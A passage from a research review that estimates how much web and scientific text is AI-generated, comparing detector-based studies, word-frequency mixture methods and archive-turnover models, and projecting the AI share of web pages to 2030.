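| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Part of the difference between domain endings comes from other features of their pages, such as language. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted every domain ending to the same mix of languages, lengths and tiers, the .com share fell to 26.4% and the .gov share rose to 7.5%. The .gov figure is partly extrapolated because the kinds of pages that occur on .gov sites make up only 22.5% of that common mix.

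The share also rises steadily from 11.6% in the best-linked tier of sites to 27.5% in the least-linked, and adjusting for language, domain ending and length barely changes this. The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the growth since December 2021, mostly because they hold 70.5% of the pages. The share rose by 24 percentage points in those tiers and by 16 in the others.

Page length matters more for training. About 30% of pages with 300 words or more contained AI text, against 15% of pages with fewer than 150 words. Long pages are 54% of eligible pages and hold a much larger fraction of the words, so the share of tokens on pages with some AI text would be closer to 30% than to the 24% share of pages. Part of the difference between long and short pages may be an artefact, because the researchers assumed that Open Pangram is equally sensitive at every length, while detectors usually miss AI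 text more often when the text is short.

### How the detectors performed on real pages

The two detectors flagged far fewer of the same pages than they should have. In the example above, Binoculars flags 159 of the 248 pages that Open Pangram flags, or 64%. In the most recent crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged.

Binoculars may be missing most AI text on the web, or many of Open Pangram's flags may be wrong. The first explanation fits He and Govindan's finding that Binoculars fails on sites written by newer models. Binoculars also flagged only 34% of a test set of essays and scientific texts that people wrote with a language model, while Open Pangram flagged 94%. The detectors' results alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

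The statistical results support the first reading. Binoculars' estimated sensitivity in the early crawls is 4.6%, about the same as its false-positive rate. Sensitivity minus the false-positive rate ranges from −0.06 to 0.04 across page types, and would be zero for a detector that flagged pages at random. Allowing the error rates to change once after 2021 raises the estimated sensitivity to roughly 18%, still far below the 36% to 73% on the test sets. Binoculars thus adds almost no information, and the estimate relies on Open Pangram.

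Open Pangram's sensitivity is uncertain as well. It caught 72% of AI texts on RAID, but the fitted value for English pages is much higher. In the early crawls, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate is as high as 0.97 for some types of page, so the fitted sensitivity for those pages must be at least 0.97. The later adjustment lowers that to about 0.93. If the true sensitivity on web pages were 0.72 instead, the same flags would mean that about 43% of English-only pages contain AI text, rather than the reported 32.8%.

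Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth. RAID's texts come mostly from 2023 models, while people now publish text from much newer ones. Pangram has updated its commercial detector to catch newer models, but both studies used an open version trained on text from 2025 models. If that version misses recent AI-generated text, both estimates are too low. A gradual loss of sensitivity would also hide some of the growth, because the statistical model allows only one change in the detectors' error rates.

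The non-English estimate is the weakest. Both studies ran Pangram's editlens_Llama-3.2-3B, whose model card lists English as its only language. The model had a sensitivity of 0.363 on non-English test texts, compared with 0.71 for the commercial Pangram 4. More than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of the researchers' validation sets cover. The fitted sensitivity for later crawls is about 0.56, but no labelled texts support the increase. When the researchers held the error rates fixed, the non-English estimate rose from 17.0% to 22.3%.

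The correction for false positives is also incomplete. The corrected estimate for December 2021 is still 1.9%, although the web contained almost no AI text then. Pangram 4 flagged almost nothing in the crawls before 2022, so most of that 1.9% is probably detector error. The same error may account for up to two percentage points of the 23.6%.

### How other assumptions change the result

Visokay and colleagues refitted their model in 16 other ways and ran a small pilot. The results show how narrow the published interval is.

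| Assumption | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reported model | 23.6% |
| 14 variants with other settings | 22.3% to 24.2% |
| Detector error rates never change | 27.7% |
| AI text does not spread over time | 5.2% |
| False-positive rate can change from crawl to crawl (pilot) | 9% to 22% |

The 5.2% estimate can be ignored because it comes from a model with no growth in AI text, which can account for the growing number of flags only if Open Pangram is worse than chance on English pages. The 27.7% estimate is more plausible, but its model fits the data much worse than the reported model does.

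The pilot is a more serious challenge. In the reported model, the false-positive rate changes once after 2021 and then stays the same. If the model instead lets it change with every crawl, rising false positives can explain much of the growth in flags, and the estimated share declines late in the series. The pilot's data could not distinguish between the two versions, so the published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% holds only if the false-positive rate changed once.

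Rising false positives are still an unlikely explanation for most of the growth. They would have to come from changes in how people write or how sites build their pages, and those changes would have to spread in step with chatbots. Pangram 3.3, which makes very few false positives, also found growth in Pew's pages. People may have picked up phrases from chatbots, but to explain most of the growth, this would have to affect a large fraction of the web within three years.

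Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 only on pages from before 2022. Scoring 1,000 random pages from August 2026 would be a direct test, and would cost at most about $400 at the rate Desai and colleagues give for Pangram 4.1. If the share were about 24%, the margin of error would be 2.6 points, small enough to distinguish it from 9%.

The interval also doesn't account for similarity between pages on the same site, so it is probably too narrow. The sample has about 72,000 pages per crawl from 20,000 domains. If all the pages on a domain were alike, the sampling error would be nearly twice as large. This similarity matters far less than the uncertainty about the detectors.

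### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

For English pages, the two estimates are 9.6% and 32.8%, a gap of 23.2 points. Visokay and colleagues write that the same detector would flag 13% to 19% if the denominator were all English-language captures and text extraction were not used. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, although they write that it "brackets" that figure. The range is still about right for the part of the gap that simple differences explain.

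The denominator is the largest of these. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little main text, while Pew, according to Search Engine Journal, scored every English page it collected. Eligible pages are 58% of all captures. If the excluded pages contained no AI text, the English-only share on Pew's denominator would be 32.8% × 0.58, or 19.0%, which is 13.8 points lower. The true effect is probably smaller, because some short pages, such as product descriptions, contain AI text.

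Differences in how pages are classified by language could account for a few more points. Pew sampled "English-language" pages, which may include some that Visokay and colleagues class as bilingual. If Pew's sample had the same proportion of bilingual pages as the crawl, the share for English and bilingual pages together would be 27.6% instead of 32.8%. On Pew's denominator, the difference is 3.0 points. The crawls are also about a month apart, which would account for about half a point at the recent growth rate for English pages.

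Correcting for detector errors explains little of the difference between the two estimates. Pew published the raw share of pages flagged as AI-generated, 9.6%. The detector's false-positive rate was about 1%, judging by crawls from before ChatGPT. At that rate, the Rogan-Gladen correction would raise Pew's figure to 12.1% if the detector's sensitivity were 0.72, or lower it to 9.3% if it were 0.93.

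| Difference between the studies | Points of the gap it could explain |
|---|---|
| Pew included pages with little text | up to 13.8 |
| Pew may have included bilingual pages | 0 to 3.0 |
| Pew's crawl was a month earlier | 0.5 |
| Pew did not correct for detector errors | −0.3 to 2.5 |
| Left for text extraction and the cut-off | 3.4 to 9.2 |

The remaining points must come mainly from differences in the text each study gave the detector and the cut-off score each used. Pew's text included menus and footers, which are mostly human-written and dilute the signal. If the score fell in proportion, a page with 300 words of AI-edited text that would score 0.3 alone, plus 300 words of menus, would score 0.15, below Pew's cut-off. The effect could be stronger if Pew's software read only the first 1,024 tokens, the maximum length in Open Pangram's training, because menus often come first.

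The effect of the cut-off is harder to judge. Pew set its cut-off to match Pangram 3.3, while Visokay and colleagues set theirs so that the detector would flag 1% of human texts in a test set. They do not report the resulting score, so their cut-off could be above or below 0.2.

Crawls from before ChatGPT suggest that Pew's procedure lowers scores generally. The 4.5% false-positive rate for English-only pages comes from a sample with too many top-tier pages. Weighting each tier by its share of eligible pages reduces the rate to about 3.2%, or 1.9% on Pew's denominator if short pages produced no flags. Pew's rate was about 1%, roughly half of that. Pew's 9.6% for July 2026 is also about half of the 18.5% that remains after adjusting for the denominator and the date. A stricter cut-off or diluted text would reduce both true and false flags in this way.

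It is still unclear which study is closer to the truth. If Pew missed half of all AI pages, its figure for dated pages published after ChatGPT's release would rise from 35% to 70%, well above Graphite's 50% for new articles. But Pew may have missed a smaller share of the AI pages that have dates, because those pages are more often articles with a long main text.

Visokay and colleagues' overall figure of 32.8% also implies an implausibly high share of recent pages. If 35% of English pages published since ChatGPT's release contain AI text and older pages contain none, 94% of the pages they counted would have to be recent. If 50% of recent pages contain AI text, 66% would have to be recent. These required shares would be lower if many owners have rewritten old pages with AI, as He and Govindan found on some sites.

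Pew's figure is at most 9.6% ÷ 0.58, or about 17%, when converted to Visokay and colleagues' denominator. So probably 17% to 33% of English pages with substantial text contain AI-generated or AI-assisted text, and the share could be higher if Open Pangram misses as much AI text on the web as it does on RAID. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their page texts and scores. Anyone could then apply Pew's cut-off of 0.2 to the same pages to see how much of the remaining gap the cut-off explains.

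## Estimating the share from word frequencies

The estimates above all start by labelling individual pages or sites, so they depend on how accurately a detector classifies each one. Other methods estimate the AI-generated share from word frequencies across a whole collection, without labelling any document. Language models favour certain words, so a collection's word frequencies shift as models write more of it, and the size of the shift gives an estimate of the share. Researchers have used these methods mainly on scientific papers, where topics and style were fairly stable before ChatGPT.

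### Treating a collection as a mixture

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, treat a collection as a blend of two sources:

observed distribution = (1 − a) × human distribution + a × AI distribution

Here a is the fraction of AI text. The human word frequencies come from old documents, and the AI frequencies come from documents that a model wrote for this purpose. The estimate of a is the value that best fits the observed words.

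Suppose that "pivotal" appears in 10 of every 1,000 human sentences and 50 of every 1,000 AI sentences, and that a new collection has it in 20 of every 1,000. Then

a = (20 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 25%

As a check, 750 human sentences would contain the word 7.5 times and 250 AI sentences 12.5 times, for a total of 20. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, with the word as a very poor detector that has a sensitivity of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Because those rates are so close, chance has a large effect on the estimate. The standard error of the 25% estimate would be about 11 points with 1,000 sentences and about 2 points with 30,000.

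Using many words at once helps more. For each sentence, the method computes the probability of seeing exactly those words in human text. It multiplies the frequencies of the words that are present by one minus the frequency of every word that is absent. It does the same with the AI frequencies, then picks the a that makes the whole collection most probable:

best a = the value that maximizes the sum over sentences of log[(1 − a) × P(sentence if human) + a × P(sentence if AI)]

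The formula wrongly treats words as independent, so the method needs testing on mixtures with a known AI-generated share. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), which introduced the method, tested it on peer reviews written for two conferences before ChatGPT's release and found errors below 1.8 and 2.4 percentage points.

### The share in scientific papers

Liang and colleagues applied the method to a collection of 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The papers came from arXiv and bioRxiv, two servers where scientists post papers before journals publish them, and from 15 Nature journals. The researchers sampled up to 2,000 papers a month from each field or source.

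"Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers" took its human word frequencies from papers published in 2020. For the AI frequencies, it had a model condense a human paragraph into an outline and then write a new paragraph from the outline, because a model that sees only a title invents results. To test the method, it mixed human and AI sentences from 3,000 papers that were published in 2022, before ChatGPT, with the AI share set at known values from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

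| Source | November 2022 | September 2024, abstracts | September 2024, introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Nature journals | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |

The November 2022 figures are almost certainly error, since ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. Error of that size is small compared with the computer science figures but makes up a large part of the mathematics figures.

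These estimates are shares of sentences, so they are closer to a share of tokens than any page count is. They cover sentences that a model substantially changed. When the researchers had a model only proofread abstracts, the estimate rose by about one percentage point. Liang and colleagues warn that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones. They tested it only up to 25%, a level that computer science had nearly reached by the end of the study.

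The AI frequencies are the least reliable input because they come from one set of models and prompts, and real authors use others. If AI sentences in the example above contained "pivotal" 30 times per 1,000 rather than 50, the same observed count would imply a share of 50% instead of 25%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out a discrepancy like this in practice. Two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated shares of 18% (Liang's group) and 35%.

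### Excess words and a lower bound

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share without using any AI text. The researchers adapted the idea of excess mortality, which compares actual deaths with the number that earlier years would predict. They took 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and projected each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024. The share of 2024 abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so models had processed at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts.

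The mixture equation shows why this is a minimum. Rearranged, it reads

excess frequency = a × (AI frequency − human frequency)

The difference in brackets can never exceed 1, so *a* is at least as large as the excess. To raise this lower bound, the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%, so they put the lower bound for 2024 at 13.5%.

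New research topics also change vocabulary. Nearly all the excess words during the COVID-19 pandemic were subject words such as "remdesivir", while those in 2024 were nearly all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives. A new topic would not make authors in every field write "delves" 28 times as often as expected.

Holzwarth and colleagues turned the lower bound into an estimate. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts from PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers, compared with an expected 33%. If every AI-edited abstract contained the word, the share of such abstracts would be 0.17 ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 25%. Many AI-edited abstracts lack it, so 25% is still a minimum. With a large enough set of words, almost every AI-edited paper contains at least one, and the minimum comes close to the true share. If the set is too large, almost every human paper also contains one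 of the words, and the division becomes unstable.

In simulations, the method came within 2 percentage points of the true share. But the simulations supplied the human word frequencies, whereas with real data the researchers have to estimate them by extending the 2018–2022 trend three more years.

By this method, 89% of full papers and 68% of abstracts showed signs of AI writing or editing in December 2025. The figure for abstracts from all of 2024 was 31%, more than twice the earlier lower bound, though the two estimates cover somewhat different collections. These results fit a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for writing assistance.

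A paper counts towards the 89% even if a model edited only one of its sections. When Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage from each paper, the figure fell to 40%. That is probably a little low, because a short passage is less likely to contain a telltale word. The figures for passages from single sections range from 32% in methods to 68% in discussions, and weighting them by the typical length of each section gives about 49%. So models had probably written or edited 40% to 50% of the passages in these papers. A developer who adds recent papers to a web crawl can therefore no longer count on them to dilute the AI text.

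The method may also miss model use when writers edit the text carefully. The 2025 estimate was 37% for papers from mostly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. Non-native speakers have more reason to use a model, but Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may also be better at noticing and deleting its odd words.

### Word counts and a detector on the same papers

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak) is a useful cross-check because it applies both Pangram and a version of the mixture method that counts adjectives to arXiv papers. On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, Pangram made no false positives, while the word method put the AI share at 1.9% for ordinary research papers and 13.1% for review papers, perhaps because human-written reviews already used many of the adjectives that chatbots favor. The study therefore applies the Rogan-Gladen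 correction to the word-based figures but not to the Pangram figures.

| Computer science papers other than reviews | Word frequencies, corrected | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| 2024 | 17% | about 8% |
| 2025 | 18.9% | 23.3% |

The 2024 row is calculated from the study's paper counts and three-year averages. The word method's estimate of AI text was about twice Pangram's in 2023 and 2024, then almost stopped rising while Pangram's nearly tripled.

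Two explanations fit. Authors may have moved from having a model polish their abstracts, which Pangram often misses, to having it write them. Or 2025 models may use fewer of the adjectives the method counts, in which case the true share rose faster than the word-based estimate did.

Both columns are based on titles and abstracts. When the researchers ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it classified only 57.9% of them as AI-generated. A share based on abstracts therefore overstates the share of whole papers.

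### Why AI-typical words levelled off on the web

The same divergence seems to appear on the web. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words and phrases that chatbots use unusually often, such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", along with some punctuation habits.

| Period | AI-typical words per 10,000 | Em dashes per 10,000 | Flagged share of .com pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 1.6% |
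| Late 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 2.8% |
| Early 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 3.8% |
| Late 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 4.7% |
| Early 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 5.5% |
| Late 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 6.6% |
| 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 9.4% |

From early 2024 to 2026, the frequency of AI-typical words barely changed, while the share of .com pages flagged as AI-generated grew two and a half times. Anyone who estimated the AI share from those words alone would have concluded that it stopped growing in early 2024.

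The contrast is partly an artefact, because the columns cover different pages. The word and punctuation counts come only from pages dated after ChatGPT's release, while the flagged share comes from all .com pages. The flagged share therefore rises as recent pages accumulate, even if the AI share of recent pages stays the same. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the time since ChatGPT's release grew about two and a half times, from about 16 months to 40. If recent pages accumulated at a steady rate, that alone could explain most of the rise. The flat word count would then agree with Graphite's plateau.

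This cannot be the full explanation, because em dashes doubled between early 2024 and 2026 on the same pages where the frequency of the listed words stayed flat. If the AI share of those pages did not change, the AI text on them must have come to contain more em dashes. If the share rose, the AI text must have come to contain fewer of the listed words. Unless people changed their own habits just as fast, AI text in 2026 therefore differs from AI text in 2024, and a method that assumes fixed AI frequencies would misestimate the AI share.

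Suppose human text contains 11.9 of the listed words per 10,000, and the AI share of recent pages rose from 20% in early 2024 to the 35% that the Pew Research Center measured in 2026. AI text would then have contained about 81 of the words per 10,000 in 2024 and 52 in 2026. This drop of about a third in the models' use of the words would have hidden a 15-point rise in the AI share.

Writers may have caused some of that drop. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and several similar words became much rarer in arXiv abstracts soon after people pointed them out in early 2024 as signs of ChatGPT, while "significant" kept spreading. They conclude that some authors now choose among a model's suggestions or edit them. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) similarly finds that "underscore" became the most prominent marker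 in full papers, and suggests that authors replace "delve" and "showcase", or that models avoid them in academic text. The list that Bestvater and colleagues used includes all of these words.

People can also start using the words that chatbots overuse in their own writing, which would make a word-based estimate too high. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct editing. It would also raise the word count, so it wouldn't explain a flat one.

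Changes in detection explain little of the observed 2.5-fold growth. Bestvater and colleagues used the same software and cut-off for every crawl, so only the text could change. Open Pangram may catch newer models' text more often, since it caught 72% of RAID's mostly older texts and 94% of a set that people wrote with current models, but that difference would inflate growth by a factor of only about 1.3.

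The starting value of 11.9 is doubtful. In early 2023, pages dated after ChatGPT's release were few and at most a few months old, so they may have been an unusual mix, with more news than later samples. Oxford commas also rose by a quarter within half a year, from 34.0 to 42.6 per 10,000 words, when chatbots had written very little of the web. If a change in the mix of pages caused part of the early rise in AI-typical words, the true human level is higher than 11.9.

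The excess-word method needs no AI text, but it does need an estimate of how people would have written without AI. This is the main obstacle to using it on web crawls, because the web's mix of pages changes much faster than the style of biomedical abstracts. Updating the AI text used in a mixture model is easier, since researchers can generate new samples with each generation of models and refit the mixture.

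## Comparing the estimates and projecting them to 2030

Word counts can be used to estimate the AI-generated share of scientific papers but not yet of web crawls, so estimates for the web as a whole still come from detectors. The table compares the main estimates. The error-correction column shows whether the researchers adjusted their result for false positives and missed AI-generated texts.

| Study | Unit | Population | Date | What counts as AI | Detector | Error correction | Result |
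|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | article | new English articles with article markup | early 2026 | more than half the text | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, averaged | none | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | page, one per host | English pages new to the Internet Archive | May 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | Pangram v3 | none | 35% |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | website | English sites archived by Common Crawl, with 15 usable pages | January to July 2026 | most of the site's prose | Binoculars | none | 20.9% |
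| Law (Ahrefs) | page, one per site | English pages new to Ahrefs's crawler | April 2025 | any AI-generated text | Ahrefs's own | none | 74.2% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | page | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | score of 0.2 or more | Open Pangram | none | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | page | all English pages in one crawl | July 2026 | score of 0.2 or more | Open Pangram | none | 9.6% |
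| Visokay and colleagues | page | pages in one crawl with 500 characters of text, any language | August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | Open Pangram and Binoculars | both kinds | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | page | the same, English only | August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | Open Pangram and Binoculars | both kinds | 32.8% |

### Where the studies agree

All the studies with data from before ChatGPT found very little AI text in that period and a steep rise afterwards. The rise does not depend on Pangram, because He, Govindan and colleagues found it with Binoculars. The studies also link AI text to commercial sites. Bestvater and colleagues and Visokay and colleagues found the highest shares on .com pages, and He, Govindan and colleagues found that AI-dominant sites sell goods and services more often than other sites. These sites are less likely to offer subscriptions or other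 reasons to return, and appear to earn money from one-off visits.

Most of the spread in the results comes from differences in what the studies count. The two figures from Bestvater and colleagues come from the same detector and crawl, and differ only in whether they include old and undated pages. Ahrefs's 74.2% would be 2.5% if it included only pure AI text. About half of the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues reported is AI-assisted text, which the method of He, Govindan and colleagues mostly leaves out.

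Even after allowing for definitions, the estimates differ in both level and trend. For English pages with substantial text in the 2026 crawls, they range from about 17% to 33%. Graphite estimates that the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI-generated share of archived pages has been growing faster since then.

### Weaknesses the studies share

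Every study in the table used a version of Pangram, except those by Ahrefs and by He, Govindan and colleagues. Agreement between the studies that used Pangram is weaker evidence than it looks, because different versions of Pangram tend to miss the same texts. On the RAID test set, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram had caught. The correlation between the two detectors' verdicts on AI texts was 0.43 on RAID and 0.56 on essays and scientific texts that people wrote with a model's help.

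False positives overlap much less, since Pangram 4 flagged almost no human pages from before 2022. The studies' shared weakness is therefore mainly missed AI text, which would make all of their estimates too low. Adding a different kind of detector helps only partly, because Open Pangram and Binoculars also tend to miss the same texts on RAID (a correlation of 0.27). Visokay and colleagues note that these shared misses bias their own estimate downward.

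Pangram also supported three of the teams. It paid for Dolezal and colleagues' scoring through a research grant, gave Visokay and colleagues credits for its commercial detector, and let Graphite use its detector. GPTZero and Copyleaks also let Graphite use theirs. Visokay and colleagues state that Pangram neither directed their decisions nor reviewed their work before release. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when people believe that AI text is widespread and detectable, but nothing in the results suggests that this interest influenced them.

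The crawls also miss pages behind a login or inside an app, and Bestvater and colleagues add that paywalled sites are probably underrepresented. The minimum lengths remove most short writing, and a long comment thread counts as a single page even if dozens of people wrote it. Visokay and colleagues say their estimates don't cover social platforms. The missing paywalled journalism probably inflates the estimated AI share of the web, while the missing social media could raise or lower it. These gaps matter less to a developer who trains on Common Crawl, because the training corpus has them too.

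All the studies except Visokay and colleagues' are limited to English, although 37% of the pages Visokay and colleagues counted in August 2026 contained no English.

### How new pages change the archive

The AI share of archived pages changes as new pages enter the crawl and old ones drop out. If the pages that drop out are a random selection, then

growth of the archived share per year = turnover × (AI share of new pages − AI share of archived pages)

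Turnover is the fraction of the crawl that newly published pages replace each year. Suppose turnover is 20%, and 50% of new pages and 10% of archived pages contain AI text. The share of archived pages with AI text then initially grows by 0.20 × (50 − 10) = 8 percentage points a year. Once that share reaches 30%, it grows by only 4 points a year.

If the share of new articles stays at 50% for good, the archived share should therefore rise toward 50% ever more slowly.

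Visokay and colleagues found the opposite. The size of the disagreement is easiest to see for English pages, since Graphite counted only English articles. The table applies the equation to the two periods for which Visokay and colleagues published growth rates. Graphite's average for the first period assumes that the AI-generated share rose linearly between its published values.

| English pages | February 2023 to January 2025 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
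|---|---|---|
| Average AI share of new articles (Graphite) | 33.6% | 50% |
| Average AI share of archived pages | 9.3% | 24.4% |
| Gap | 24.3 points | 25.6 points |
| Measured growth per year | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| Turnover needed | 28% | 42% |

The gap was slightly wider in the second period, so some acceleration is consistent with Graphite's plateau. But at a constant turnover of 28%, growth would have risen only from 6.7 to 7.1 points a year. The wider gap does not explain the other 3.7 points.

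Website owners may have added AI text to old pages, which would raise the archived share without any turnover. About three quarters of archived English pages were still free of AI text in the second period, so owners would have had to rewrite about 5% of those pages each year. This is plausible, though nobody has measured how often it happens.

Pages other than articles may also have adopted AI later. Suppose the AI share of all new English pages averaged only 20% in the first period. The equation then gives a turnover of about 63% and an AI share of about 42% among new pages in the second period. That would explain the acceleration without contradicting Graphite, but only if the crawl replaces its pages very quickly.

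The figures from Bestvater and colleagues imply that only about 27% of the crawl dates from after ChatGPT's release, so turnover would be about 9% a year. At that rate, the share of archived English pages containing AI text would have grown by less than 7 points a year in the second period, even if every new page had contained AI text. This estimate of turnover is weak because dated pages are not typical of the web, but it is far below the rate that the other two studies' results require.

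The detectors may also account for some of the acceleration, if their false-positive rates kept rising after 2021. Page length may have contributed too. Among the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted, the share with at least 300 words rose from 49% to 54% between 2019 and 2026. Detectors find AI text more easily in long pages, so the measured AI share would have risen somewhat even if the true share had not.

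Common Crawl's own choices complicate the estimates. It changed its crawling policy during the period to combat link spam, and the number of domains in its records varied considerably from crawl to crawl. A page can therefore enter the archive without being new, or leave it while still online.

### Three projections to 2030

The projections below illustrate what different assumptions lead to. All three start from the estimates by Visokay and colleagues for pages in all languages. The share was 23.6% on August 13, 2026, after growing by 8.1 points a year for 1.56 years. It was therefore 23.6 − 8.1 × 1.56 = 10.9% on January 19, 2025. The end of 2028 is 2.38 years after the August 2026 estimate, and the end of 2030 is 4.38 years after it.

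In the **straight-line** projection, the share keeps growing by 8.1 points a year and reaches 23.6 + 8.1 × 2.38 = 43% at the end of 2028 and 59% at the end of 2030.

A **logistic curve** is S-shaped and often describes how a new technology spreads. Growth is slow at first, fastest at 50%, and slow again near 100%. The odds, meaning the share divided by one minus the share, grow by the same factor every year. They rose from 0.109 ÷ 0.891 = 0.123 in January 2025 to 0.236 ÷ 0.764 = 0.309 in August 2026, a factor of 1.80 a year. If that rate continues, the odds at the end of 2028 would be 0.309 × 1.80^2.38 = 1.26, and the share would be 1.26 ÷ 2.26 = 56%. The share would reach 80% at the end of 2030.

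**Convergence to a 50% ceiling.** This projection assumes that the share approaches Graphite's plateau without passing it. The distance to 50% shrank from 39.1 points to 26.4, a factor of 0.778 per year. At that rate, the distance is 26.4 × 0.778^2.38 = 14.5 points at the end of 2028, so the share is 35% then and 41% at the end of 2030.

The same calculations for English-only pages start from 15.9% in January 2025 and 32.8% in August 2026.

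| Projection | All pages, end of 2028 | All pages, end of 2030 | English only, end of 2028 | English only, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ceiling | 35% | 41% | 44% | 47% |
| Straight line | 43% | 59% | 59% | 80% |
| Logistic curve | 56% | 80% | 67% | 87% |

The English figures matter more to a developer who filters its corpus for English, as the Allen Institute for AI does. Those projected for 2030 range from just under half to nearly nine tenths.

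The turnover equation gives the AI share of new pages that each projection implies. The 50% ceiling comes from fixing that share at 50% and turnover at 25% a year. If turnover stays at 25%, the straight line requires the AI share of new pages to be 32 points above that of the archive (8.1 ÷ 0.25), which means 56% in August 2026, 75% at the end of 2028 and 91% at the end of 2030. Extending the line to the end of 2030 therefore means predicting that human-only pages will be rare among new ones by then.

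The logistic curve is even harder to reconcile with turnover. At the end of 2028, it rises by about 14.6 percentage points a year and implies that 44% of archived pages contain no AI text. Even if every new page contained AI text, new pages would have to replace the archive at a rate of at least 14.6 ÷ 44 = 33% a year. By the end of 2030, the minimum is 47%. The curve can be right only if turnover is much faster than 25% a year, or if owners add AI text to a large number of old pages.

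The choice between the projections therefore depends mostly on whether the AI share of new pages will rise well above half. Graphite's data suggest that this share has stopped rising for English articles. If the same is true of other pages and languages, the ceiling is the best guide. It may be too high for the web as a whole, because AI text has spread more slowly on non-English pages.

All three projections also depend on an uncertain starting level. In the small pilot that let the false-positive rate change with every crawl, the estimated share fell late in the series. If that estimate is right, even the direction of the three curves is wrong.

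### Testing the projections on past data

Applying the methods to earlier data tests how well they would have predicted the share in August 2026. Working back another 1.96 years from January 2025 at 4.6 points a year gives a share of 1.9% in February 2023. The table projects the February 2023 and January 2025 shares to August 2026.

| Projection | Predicted for August 2026 | Error against 23.6% |
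|---|---|---|
| 50% ceiling | 17% | 7 points too low |
| Straight line | 18% | 5 points too low |
| Logistic curve | 35% | 11 points too high |

The ceiling and the line were too low because growth sped up. The logistic curve was too high because the odds grew by a factor of 2.6 a year in the first period but only 1.8 a year in the second.

The published interval for August 2026 runs from 22.9% to 24.4%, or less than one point either way. The projections missed by 7 to 15 times that much in 19 months. The interval reflects uncertainty in the statistical model's estimate of the current share, not in how the share will change. A projection to the end of 2030 covers nearly three times as long as those 19 months. If the straight line's error grew in proportion to time, it would be about 15 points by then.

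The logistic forecast is also very sensitive to the starting value. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate for December 2021, when the web held almost no AI text, was also 1.9%, so much of the February 2023 figure is probably detector error. If the true share in February 2023 was 0.5%, the logistic curve would have predicted 61% for August 2026, while the straight-line forecast would have changed only from 18% to 19%. Small errors in estimates for the early years, when most detections were false positives, can therefore badly distort a forecast based on relative growth.

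The half-yearly .com series from Bestvater and colleagues gives a second test. Before ChatGPT's release, Open Pangram flagged about 1.1% of .com pages. Subtracting this false-positive rate leaves 0.6% for early 2023, 4.4% for early 2025 and 8.3% for 2026. From the first two values, a straight line would have predicted 6.3% for 2026 and a logistic curve 11.7%, so the line was again too low and the logistic curve too high. Without the subtraction, the logistic curve predicts 9.8% against a measured 9.4%, but this close match is an accident of the false positives.

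In both tests the actual share fell between the line and the logistic curve. Averaging the two for all pages gives about 49% at the end of 2028 and 70% at the end of 2030. That average would have missed the August 2026 figure by only 3 points, but a method chosen after seeing which one worked is a poor guide to the future. The two tests are not independent, since both use Common Crawl and Open Pangram. They are also easier than real forecasting, because Visokay and colleagues estimated all 71 crawls together, and data from 2026 therefore helped determine their figures for 2023 and 2025. A forecaster in January 2025 would have had less reliable numbers.

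### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts of the AI-generated share give both a number and a method, and research papers mostly repeat figures from elsewhere. *Proof of Humanity* (2025), a proposal for certifying human-made content, credits the McKinsey Global Institute with an estimate that synthetic content could exceed 90% of all digital information produced by 2030. *Dream machine* (2026) cites forecasts by Gartner and Europol that 90% to 99% of online content will be AI-generated or AI-assisted by 2030. Europol's report gave an upper limit of 90% by 2026, so the citation changes both the date and the range.

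The nearest thing to a data-based forecast is by Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, which borrows equations from the study of infectious disease. Training corpora and AI models are two populations that infect each other. Models put AI text into the corpora, and the corpora contaminate the next models. Whether contamination persists depends on the basic reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the number of new infections that one case causes in a fully susceptible population:

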